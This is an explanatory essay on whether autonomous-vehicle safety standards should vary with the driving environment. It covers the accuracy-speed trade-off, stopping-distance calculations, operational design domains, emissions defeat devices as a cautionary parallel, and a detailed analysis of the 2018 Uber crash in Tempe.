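# Safety standards for autonomous driving that vary with the driving environment

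## The trade-off, the driving environment and the kinds of standard

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for part or all of a trip. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Companies already carry passengers in driverless taxis, and regulators in several parts of the world are writing safety standards for ADSs. An ADS can often get a better picture of the road by taking longer, but the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. Anyone writing a standard therefore has to consider who decides how long an ADS may take, and whether the limit should be the same everywhere.

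The accuracy-speed trade-off is the choice between waiting for a more accurate picture of the vehicle's surroundings and deciding sooner on a less accurate one. Accuracy is how closely the system's picture matches the facts. Speed here means decision speed, or how quickly the system turns sensor data into an action. It does not refer to driving speed. Manufacturers' engineers normally settle the trade-off among themselves, but Cooper and Levy (2022) proposed in *Fast or Accurate?* that regulators should have a say in it.

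### One decision, from sensor to brake

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car, cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Recognition software detects the person and estimates their position. Tracking software links that detection to earlier ones to estimate the person's direction and speed. The system then predicts where the person is heading, plans a response, such as braking, and carries it out. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, contrasts this chain of separate modules with end-to-end systems, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to steering and braking. Both designs need time to compute, and the time from the pedestrian's step to the car's response is called the latency.

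The most direct use of extra time is to collect more data. A detector that merges several lidar frames has more points to work from. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) tested one detector with between one and nine frames. Its score for finding and placing objects (mean average precision, out of 100) rose from 46.7 with one frame to 56.3 with nine, while its latency rose from 31 to 99 milliseconds. They then rescored the detections against where the objects were when the computation finished. On this stricter measure, three frames scored highest, at 50.3, and nine frames scored 43.7, slightly below the 45.5 for a single frame.

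The gains from extra frames also shrink. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), which used recordings from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, a second frame added 0.68 points and a fifth frame only 0.17. A larger model added 3.08 points. The system was designed to label recorded data after the drive, so it could tolerate longer delays than a car in traffic can.

General-purpose AI models that handle both images and text are an extreme case. *DrivingBench* (2026) put several of them in control of a real Toyota Corolla, which could keep moving while they computed. The median time to a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for the fastest model, Astra, to 22.2 seconds for the slowest, Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the latest image and the command based on it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025)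 recommends running tracking and the search for free road space on a fast path, with slower reasoning about rare events in parallel, so that the slower reasoning does not delay braking.

Trackers spend time in another way, by waiting for a second look. Detectors sometimes report objects that do not exist, so a tracker may ignore a new object until it has turned up in several frames running. The wait reduces false alarms (reactions to a hazard that is not there) but can add misses (failures to react to one that is). Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, varied the wait on recordings of cars with a frame every tenth of a second:

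| Frames before the tracker accepts a car | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797 | 693 |
| 3 | 365 | 788 |
| 5 | 278 | 988 |

Three frames gave the best overall score, but that score weights false alarms and misses equally, and missing a pedestrian in the road is worse than a false alarm. A faster processor would not shorten the delay much, because most of it is the time until the next frame arrives.

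Sensor readings can also conflict. In Cooper and Levy's example, a pedestrian may enter one camera's view before another's, and reconciling the two takes time. An extra sensor therefore adds information but also processing. In tests by Tanaka and colleagues, a model that combined camera and lidar data scored 68.4, against 64.3 for a lidar-only model, but it took 119 milliseconds rather than 80. When the delay was counted, the lidar-only model scored higher, 53.6 to 49.2.

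Better technology eases this trade-off. When the same researchers ran optimised software on the same graphics card, the combined model still took about twice as long as the lidar-only one (20 milliseconds against 9), but it now scored higher, 68.0 to 64.3, with the delay included. They also tuned a lidar detector to be quicker and slightly more accurate than the standard version. But at any given level of technology, a maker still has to choose between slower, more accurate settings and quicker, less accurate ones, and the better choice depends partly on the computer in the car.

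### Stopping distance and time to spare

How much latency a car can afford is mostly a matter of simple mechanics. A vehicle that brakes for a hazard covers a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where d is the stopping distance in metres, v is the driving speed in metres per second, t is the latency in seconds and a is the deceleration under braking, in metres per second squared. The first term is the ground the car covers before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance itself.

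Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), has a latency of half a second and can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before braking and 400/16 = 25 metres while braking, so it stops in 35 metres. Another half-second of latency would increase the stopping distance to 45 metres.

The same formula can be turned round. Let D be the distance to the hazard. The car stops in time only if d is no greater than D, so the longest latency it can afford is the value of t at which the two are equal:

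time to spare = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

If the hazard is 60 metres away, the car in the example has (60 − 25)/20 = 1.75 seconds to get from the first sensor reading to the brakes gripping. This is the deadline by which the computation must give its answer. Collisions can rise abruptly with delay, as they did in the tests in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) once the added delay reached 150 milliseconds.

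Some invented but plausible numbers show how far the time to spare can move from one place to another.

| Situation | Driving speed | Distance to hazard | Deceleration | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country road, dry, person visible far ahead | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 150 m | 8 m/s² | 4.4 s |
| Crowded street, dry, person steps out | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12 m | 8 m/s² | 0.6 s |
| Foggy motorway, wet, stationary car ahead | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 80 m | 5 m/s² | none (−0.3 s) |
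| Same motorway, lower driving speed | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 80 m | 5 m/s² | 2.0 s |

On the country road, a tracker could wait for five or even twenty frames without harm. On the crowded street, waiting for five frames at a tenth of a second each would use up nearly all the available time. In the fog, the available time is negative, so no computer is fast enough, and the car can avoid a collision only if it was already driving more slowly. Driving at 72 km/h instead of 108 km/h would make the collision avoidable, with two seconds to spare. Any rule about latency therefore also indirectly regulates driving speed.

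The formula is cruder than the table makes it look, because it assumes a stationary hazard, constant deceleration and a car that brakes in a straight line. D is also an estimate from the sensors. If the system on the crowded street estimated that the pedestrian was 15 metres away when the true distance was 12, it would calculate that it had about 0.9 seconds to spare instead of 0.6. So a system that uses the formula to decide how long it can keep gathering data already needs a fairly accurate estimate of D. The shortest wait is not always the safest, because braking hard for a false alarm can cause a collision from behind. A car can sometimes slow gently while it gathers more data, which reduces the trade-off but does not remove it.

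### The operational design domain

Regulators can already describe driving environments using a system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive. These are usually road type, geographic area, driving speed, weather and light, and some descriptions add traffic.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, describes one of the broadest domains in such documents. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit, day and night, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice. Mercedes-Benz's domain was far narrower. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), it covered freeways and highways in daylight at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and excluded heavy fog,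 smoke and dust.

The manufacturer declares the ODD. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's current deployment rules, requires the company to identify the domain, certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it, and list conditions that the system cannot handle reliably. The department then decides on the permit. Sierra Daily News reported that it can also impose its own limits on location, speed and weather where public safety requires them. Domains grow as companies gain experience. An earlier California DMV approval, for example, restricted Waymo to roads with speed limits of 65 mph or less and to weather no worse than rain and light fog.

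The ODD is a coarse unit for a standard that varies with the environment, though it looks like the natural one. A Waymo car could leave a clear freeway, turn into a crowded street and run into fog within half an hour, all inside one ODD. Every row of the table above also falls within that ODD. A requirement for the whole ODD would set one balance for all of these situations, which is the problem a varying standard is supposed to solve. Waymo's system already adjusts somewhat within the ODD, tending to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. (The company says this helps the car respond to surrounding traffic, which also slows down. It does not mention extra time for recognition.) Makers also draw the boundaries of their ODDs, so two companies on the same street can declare very different ones. If requirements depended on the declaration, each company would have a reason to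 word it carefully.

### What a standard can require, and who checks

An implementation standard is a rule about how a maker must build or set a system. California, for example, requires the vehicle to carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. For the accuracy-speed trade-off, the equivalent would be a fixed limit on latency, say 100 milliseconds from sensor to decision. An inspector could check that easily, but it would be a poor guide to safety. The nine-frame detector that Tanaka and colleagues tested would pass at 99 milliseconds, although it did worse than the three-frame version once they counted the delay. A limit tight enough for a crowded street would also rule out longer processing on an empty road, where the delay would do no harm. Regulators could write a separate limit for each environment, but they would have to work out the numbers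 and revise them as hardware improved.

A performance standard sets a result that the system must achieve in stated conditions and leaves the method to the maker. In California, for example, a company must direct its driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message, but can choose how. A braking standard might require a car travelling at 36 km/h to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead. The maker could then choose any combination of accuracy and decision speed that passed the test. Such a standard can vary with the environment through separate tests for darkness, rain or higher driving speeds. Its weakness is that it misses any condition nobody thought to test. Very general wording avoids that gap, but compliance is hard to measure. For example, UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules require an ADS to drive at least as well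 as a competent human driver.

A process standard governs how the maker works and what it must document. California now asks for a description of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case, the maker could explain why its system waits longer on a country road than in a city centre, and show the data behind each setting. The regulator doesn't have to know the right latency in advance, but someone has to be able to judge the argument, and the California DMV allows for outside experts in its reviews.

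Whichever kind of rule applies, someone must confirm that a vehicle complies. Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The European Union uses type approval for automated vehicles, combining performance requirements and tests with documents from the maker and a safety management system. The United Nations (2026) has circulated a draft regulation on ADSs under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. A companion UN text lets each country choose between type approval and self-certification, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

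Under the American system of self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves them before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, checks them afterwards. Cooper and Levy point out that this leaves the agency with the work and cost of collecting data and deciding whether to seek a recall. Unless a specific standard covers how long a system waits, the maker can therefore choose that time without showing the choice to any federal official before the car goes on sale. California's permit adds an earlier check, but only for vehicles on that state's roads.

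## The 2022 proposal to regulate the accuracy-speed trade-off

Cooper and Levy wanted officials to be able to examine how a car balances accuracy against response speed, both before it goes on sale and after a crash. Cooper was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, where Levy taught information science. They published *Fast or Accurate?* in a law journal, and much of it explains to lawyers why a car with several sensors cannot have both a perfect picture of the road and an instant response.

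### The argument

A distributed system is a group of computers that each hold their own data and exchange messages to work on a shared task. Cooper and Levy treat a self-driving car as a distributed system, with the cameras, lidar and other sensors as the computers. To explain why reconciling the sensors' records takes time, they borrow a comparison from a 1985 computer science paper, in which several photographers try to capture a sky full of migrating birds. No single photograph covers the whole sky, the photographers cannot all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving. Joining the pictures so that each bird is counted only once takes time, and someone who hurries may count some birds twice.

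Designers of most distributed systems choose one balance between accuracy and speed and keep it. A social network shows its pages quickly, even if some comments appear out of order. A cash machine is slower because the account balance has to be right. But a car moves between environments, so Cooper and Levy describe its trade-off as a "movable dial" that should depend on the context. The best setting may differ between cars and change during a single trip. Messages from other vehicles and traffic lights would give the car more information to reconcile.

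They then argue that the setting is a public matter. A car that stops abruptly may injure its passenger, and one that fails to stop may kill a pedestrian. A car that always crept along would be safer but not much use. Whoever sets the dial therefore decides how much risk to accept and who bears it, and when engineers do so privately, the decision never reaches public debate. (Cooper and Levy add that safety and efficiency do not map neatly onto accuracy and speed. In a crowded street, for instance, the quick decision may be the safe one.)

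Public bodies already make trade-offs between accuracy and speed. The US Food and Drug Administration usually requires several phases of trials before it approves a drug, accepting the delay to get better evidence. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, relies mainly on recalls rather than approval before sale. Courts balance thorough fact-finding against filing deadlines. These comparisons make it plausible that officials can reason about the trade-off, although a car must respond within fractions of a second, while a drug regulator has months to weigh the evidence.

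Cooper and Levy ask computer scientists to build tools that would show regulators how a manufacturer has handled the trade-off, including how far a car's sensors disagreed and for how long. They do not propose a numerical standard themselves. Regulators could use the tools to set standards before cars are sold, and to decide on recalls after crashes such as Uber's in 2018, the article's main example. They cite Facebook's tools for detecting inconsistent data as a precedent, but accept that these would not transfer directly to cars.

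Cooper and Levy discuss a standard that varies with the environment only in footnote 60. They write that a standard could consist of policies for handling the trade-off in "diverse, dynamic ODDs" rather than prescribe one implementation. They call the technical side an open research area and leave it out of the main text for clarity. Elsewhere they say that choosing how to set the trade-off in particular cases is beyond the article's scope.

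Much of the argument comes from *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (2021), a computer science paper in which Cooper, Levy and De Sa called the trade-off a "tunable dial" and suggested that its setting might need to depend on the ODD. With a pedestrian directly ahead, they argued, an extra half-second spent on making sure would be catastrophic. If the hazard were a deep pothole in the distance, however, the car might do better to slow down and work out whether to drive over it or around it. The law article replaces the pothole with a distant pedestrian on an empty country road, which makes the comparison cleaner because the hazard is the same in both places.

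Cooper discussed the accuracy-speed trade-off again in a dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Other people seem to have published few responses to the proposal, so most of the objections below come from related debates.

### The two examples in numbers

Cooper and Levy give no driving speeds or distances for the country road and the city street, so the table uses assumed values in the previous section's formula for time to spare. It also assumes braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but much gentler than an emergency stop on a dry road.

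| | Country road | City street |
|---|---|---|
| Driving speed | 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) | 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) |
| Distance to pedestrian | 150 m | 15 m |
| Braking distance | 49.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Time to spare | 4.5 s | 0.24 s |
| If the car waits 0.5 s before braking | Stops about 90 m short | Hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h |

In half a second the city car covers 5.6 metres, which leaves 9.4 metres for braking. It then hits the pedestrian at √(11.1² − 2 × 5 × 9.4), or about 5.4 m/s (19 km/h). If the half-second is added to the 0.24 seconds, as the word "extra" suggests, the car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h.

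The country car has nearly twenty times as long to decide, so no single delay suits both. A half-second delay is harmless on the country road but causes a collision in the city. A delay of 0.2 seconds lets the city car stop in time, but it makes the country car decide with more than four seconds unused. This leads to more false alarms, as the quickest setting did in the tracking tests by Weng and colleagues. Another of their settings waited for a fifth frame, which takes 0.4 seconds. That is too long on this city street but hardly noticeable on the country road. An intermediate delay of one second would also fail, because the city car would hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

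The time to spare is an upper limit, though, and the best wait is usually shorter. If the country car brakes at once, it can stop with a gentle deceleration of about 1.6 m/s². If it waits two seconds, it needs 2.3 m/s², and if it waits four and a half, it needs the full 5 m/s², with no margin for a wrong estimate of the distance.

The city result also depends heavily on the assumed braking and speed. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the car would have 0.66 seconds to spare, enough for the half-second wait. At 30 km/h instead of 40, it would have almost a second to spare, even with the weaker braking. So "city street" is too vague a category for a rule about delay. The rule would also have to account for driving speed, the distance at which people appear and the grip of the road.

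### The case for one fixed rule

A regulator might still prefer a single limit. Suppose every car had to start braking within 0.2 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view. An inspector could check this with a test track, a dummy and a clock. A maker whose car took 0.25 seconds could not argue that the street was quieter than it looked, and its competitors would face the same limit. After a crash, a court could compare the car's log with the rule. In *How They Did It*, their study of cheating in emissions tests, Contag, Li and colleagues describe similar advantages of standard, public test conditions, which allow an independent party to run the test fairly and openly.

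A fixed rule also works when the car misjudges where it is, because the mistake does not change the permitted delay. Under a varying rule, a car that mistook a busy street for a quiet road would choose a long wait where it was most dangerous. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that standards for vehicle performance normally assume a well-defined context. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the driver decides whether the road and traffic are suitable. An ADS has to recognise the context itself, and they doubt that a traditional performance standard could test this ability.

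London and Danks would rather have regulators approve cars in stages, as they do with drugs. A maker would start with simulations and closed tracks, move to monitored driving on real roads in easy conditions, and then add harder conditions. The approval would cover the hardware, the software, and the places where the maker expects them to work. A delivery truck that switched from driving a few set routes to serving any address in a city would need a new assessment, even if the truck itself were the same. A regulator could review the truck's dial settings during that assessment, although London and Danks do not discuss the dial.

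A single limit still has to suit the most demanding street. A natural fix is to apply it only in emergencies, for example when a person appears within 20 metres. This would keep much of the simplicity, but the rule would already vary somewhat with the situation. The remaining question is how much variation an inspector can handle.

### Software that recognises the test

A rule that varies by environment gives the software a lawful reason to detect its environment and change its behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests with software that did the same. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software in its diesel cars turned the full emissions controls on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

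The test was easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of driving speeds, which lasts about 31 minutes in the main American test. Contag and colleagues found that the software used clues such as elapsed time and distance, and Scientific American also lists steering wheel position and air pressure. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating device in 406.

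A self-driving car could easily recognise a test track from the empty asphalt and the dummy moving along a fixed line. Its maker could program it to react quickly there and to wait longer on public roads, where passengers dislike needless braking. If an inspector found the difference, the maker could argue that the rule allows different settings because a test track and a city street are different environments.

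Volkswagen cheated under a fixed limit, so a fixed rule does not prevent cheating, but a varying rule changes the defence available to the maker. The closest parallel is in Europe, where the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the Volkswagen scandal. The University of Michigan reported that about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. These makers claimed legal exemptions for particular driving conditions rather than hiding their devices, and some such exemptions are valid. Investigators then have to argue about whether each exemption was justified, which is much harder than proving that a secret switch exists.

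Adding test conditions would not be enough if makers knew all of them in advance. American truck engines in the 1990s had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of engine speed and load. The engines passed, but after a while on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to favour responsiveness over clean exhaust, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the makers agreed to pay $83 million.

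One answer is to require disclosure, as American emissions law does. The law allows controls that respond to temperature, vehicle speed or similar conditions, but the maker must list them all to obtain a certificate. According to Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, Volkswagen had not declared its switch. A driving standard could likewise require makers to declare each condition that changes how long the car waits, and by how much. An undeclared change would then break the rule, whatever the maker's intentions.

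Disclosure only works if somebody can find what a maker has left out. After the scandal, EPA told car makers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Outsiders can also check, using the seven-step method in ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) for finding suspicious changes by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. To test automated driving, an inspector could vary the dummy's clothes, the traffic and the time of day without notice. But no two makers would then face quite the same test, and uniformity was one of the attractions of a fixed rule.

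Inspectors could also read the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that found Volkswagen's device automatically, but they already knew what it looked like, and the engine's settings were constants described in technical documents. In a car driven by one large neural network, the wait may not correspond to any single constant.

### Agreement between sensors and correctness

The proposal's definition of accuracy is also a problem. Cooper and Levy explain in a footnote that the formal term for what they call accuracy is "consistency", meaning agreement among the parts of a distributed system. They chose the more familiar word for their legal readers. But sensors can agree and still be wrong. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar might both report an empty road when a car is standing on it. Sensor systems can also disagree harmlessly, as when one detector labels an object a cyclist and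 another labels it a pedestrian, and the car should brake in either case.

This weakens the proposed tools more than the argument for regulation. An instrument that recorded disagreement between sensors would show nothing unusual in the fog. It would also miss the gain from extra lidar frames, which can improve detection even with only one sensor. Cooper and colleagues are more careful in the 2021 paper, where they discuss agreement between computers separately from the errors of machine-learning models and note that a model can work from slightly outdated data and still give a good enough answer. Agreement and correctness can both take time, so there is a trade-off under either definition of accuracy. But a standard meant to protect pedestrians has to measure correctness, for which agreement is at best indirect evidence.

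### Judging results instead

Some would say that a regulator should judge an autonomous car by its results and ignore how it trades accuracy against speed. There are good reasons not to prescribe that trade-off. People care whether a car hits someone and hardly at all whether it waited for two frames or five, and the manufacturer knows its system better than any official does.

Results are also an incomplete guide to safety. Crash data arrive only after people have been hurt, and serious crashes are rare enough that a bad setting could stay in use for a long time before anyone could detect it in the data. Totals can also hide differences between driving environments. London and Danks consider a claim such as "accident-free for two million miles" relatively uninformative because it omits where the car drove. Waymo's
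place-by-place crash record supplies some of that detail. Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that a good overall balance of risk is not sufficient, and that a company should also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk unfairly onto some people. A fleet with an excellent average could fail on both counts if its cars waited too long to act in crowded streets and offset the added risk on empty roads.

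Tests that a car must pass catch some of these problems before sale, but The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* warns that firms may satisfy the letter of such a standard at the expense of its purpose. The objection is therefore strong against a rule that dictates the waiting time but weaker against a duty to disclose it, which is closer to what Cooper and Levy ask for. An official who knew the settings could check whether the car passed its test with the same settings it uses on the road.

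### Recording and liability

Cooper and Levy also want better evidence after a crash. A complete log would let investigators replay what the car's computers did, but logging uses computing power that the car needs for driving. Because the recorder has its own accuracy-speed trade-off, Cooper and Levy want standards for what it must capture. Good records would help investigators tell a deliberate setting from a software bug, so that a maker could not blame its own mistake on an unavoidable trade-off. They might also reduce the need for expert witnesses, which would make it cheaper for injured people to sue.

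Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, expects less from lawsuits, because courts will struggle to extract the relevant information from makers. Fodouop proposes that NHTSA instead reconstruct each crash using the makers' driving data and simulations, and revise its standards accordingly. The agency would have to change its methods considerably. Its 2021 order on crash reporting asked makers to describe crashes in a text box, although a car's sensors can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour. The scheme could suit a varying standard, since the agency could correct the requirement for the kind of place where the crash happened, but it would learn that the requirement was wrong only after the crash.

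### Measuring the dial from outside

All of these schemes would work better if someone outside the company could measure how it has balanced accuracy against speed. The obvious experiment is to send a dummy into the road and time the car's response, but a late response has several possible causes. The sensors may have picked up the dummy late, the computer may be slow, the software may have waited for confirmation, or the car may have planned a late, firm stop. An experimenter could narrow this down by repeating the run with one camera partly covered, so that the sensors disagree. The additional delay would give a rough estimate of how long the system takes to resolve the conflict, though the covered camera might also make the car more cautious for other reasons.

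Latency also changes from moment to moment. *COLA* (2023) studies the slowest responses of driverless systems, which averages hide. It describes latency requirements as dynamic and the systems as sensitive to traffic. The paper adds a faster path to Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and compares commuting times with and without it because quicker decisions may be more conservative. An outside observer of a cautious car therefore cannot tell whether it decides quickly on little evidence or slowly on good evidence.

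The setting also affects how often the system is wrong, and measuring the error rate takes many runs. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 2,300 runs with each car to distinguish one that misses one pedestrian in 100 from one that misses two. Each additional environment in the standard would require the same number of runs again. Simulation would be far cheaper, but it requires the maker's software and a realistic simulation of the car's sensors.

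Even the manufacturer may not have a figure for how much inconsistency its system can tolerate. According to Cooper and colleagues, developers of distributed machine-learning systems often adjust them by watching overall performance, or choose from a few preset options, without a formal account of how the low-level setting produces the result. Cooper and colleagues suggest analysing the program to set limits on the inconsistency it can tolerate. For a car, the analysis would also have to relate those limits to driving speed, distance and weather before an inspector could use them to judge whether half a second was too long.

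## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, obtained the system's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to check Cooper and Levy's claims about the crash against.

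### The last six seconds

The road was dry, the streetlights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that label and from the object's earlier positions, or tracking history. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it predicted that the object would not move. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

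| Seconds before impact | Driving speed (mph) | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | None; treated as new | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Lost | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Building up again | Along the lane to the car's left |
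| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Lost at each switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Lost | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Building up again | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Lost | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Lost | In the car's lane: emergency recognised, one-second wait begins |
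| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Not stated | In the car's lane: wait ends, alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Judging by the positions NTSB gives, Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 m/s. The software never predicted that she would cross the road. Even when it kept the same label for her long enough to build up some history, it assumed she was heading along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The car had slowed slightly before then, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

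### The one-second wait

Uber called the wait "action suppression". For one second after recognising an emergency, the system held back its braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. Uber told NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could set off extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The fear was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.)

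So the wait traded speed for accuracy, and Uber had chosen it to reduce false alarms. But it applied only in emergencies, which the system defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or would require the deceleration to build up faster than 5 m/s² per second. With more room than that, the car braked without the wait. The software therefore waited only when, by its own limits, it had no time to spare. There was some logic to this, since very hard braking is also the most dangerous response to a false alarm, but it made sense only if somebody else was ready to brake.

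Vasquez, the safety operator, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. The system alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* incorrectly reports that the alert came when the wait began.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. It rarely checked the videos of its drivers and had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* to naming Vasquez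 as the cause, arguing that 72 uneventful trips round the same route would dull anyone's vigilance. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, according to Streetsblog California (2019).

### Cooper and Levy's reading

Cooper and Levy write that the car's sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead, that the car failed to decide what to do for "over six seconds", and that the sensors agreed only after it had hit her. That figure is slightly too high, since the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It may come from early news coverage of NTSB's preliminary report, such as KJZZ (2018), which gave six seconds.

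NTSB does not describe any conflict between the sensors. Radar supplied the first label, and NTSB attributes every later one to lidar, so most of the label changes were between successive lidar readings. The sensor data may still have conflicted, because the software combined radar, lidar and cameras, and Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

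At almost every point in the table, the software had a definite prediction and drove on accordingly, so it is also wrong to say that it failed to decide. It reached its predictions quickly, but they were wrong, and the only deliberate delay was one second near the end. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary findings, more accurately calls the crash a failure of perception and planning.

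Cooper and Levy also doubt that the driver could have helped, because people need about 17 seconds to regain full control of an automated car. NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or softened it. Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands and foot hovering over the controls, so the 17-second figure seems a poor fit. (NTSB's estimate even looks cautious. It appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that keeps going. The stopping-distance formula gives the driver about 0.8 seconds more.)

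Two faults contributed more to the crash than the wait did. The software discarded the positions that would have shown Herzberg crossing the road, and it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. Uber had little excuse for the second fault. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained them to expect jaywalkers. Cooper and Levy have a stronger case when they say that the car could safely have slowed down while the uncertainty lasted.

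### Which rule would have saved her

The effect of a fixed maximum latency depends on the point from which it is measured. If it is measured from first detection, Uber's software arguably complied, because it assigned a label almost at once. If it is measured from when the software recognises an emergency, a limit of 0.2 seconds would have prohibited the wait. That alone would have changed little, because the system was also designed not to brake hard unless doing so would prevent the collision. It would have sounded its alert and begun slowing gently a second earlier.

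If the rule had also made the car brake as hard as its settings allowed, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 39, based on the speeds in the table. The settings capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Uber later let deceleration build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

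Volvo's disabled system would probably have done better. In Volvo's simulations it braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, mostly by giving her time to get out of the way. In the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

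A duty to slow down while uncertain would have taken effect much earlier, without the software having to identify Herzberg. If cars had been required to decelerate at a gentle 2 m/s² once the label for an object near their path had changed twice, Uber's car would have begun slowing 4.2 seconds before the impact, about 80 metres away. It would have reached the crossing point 1.3 seconds later than it did, at about 20 mph. By then Herzberg would have walked a little over two metres further, probably enough to clear the car, which struck her just to the right of its centre.

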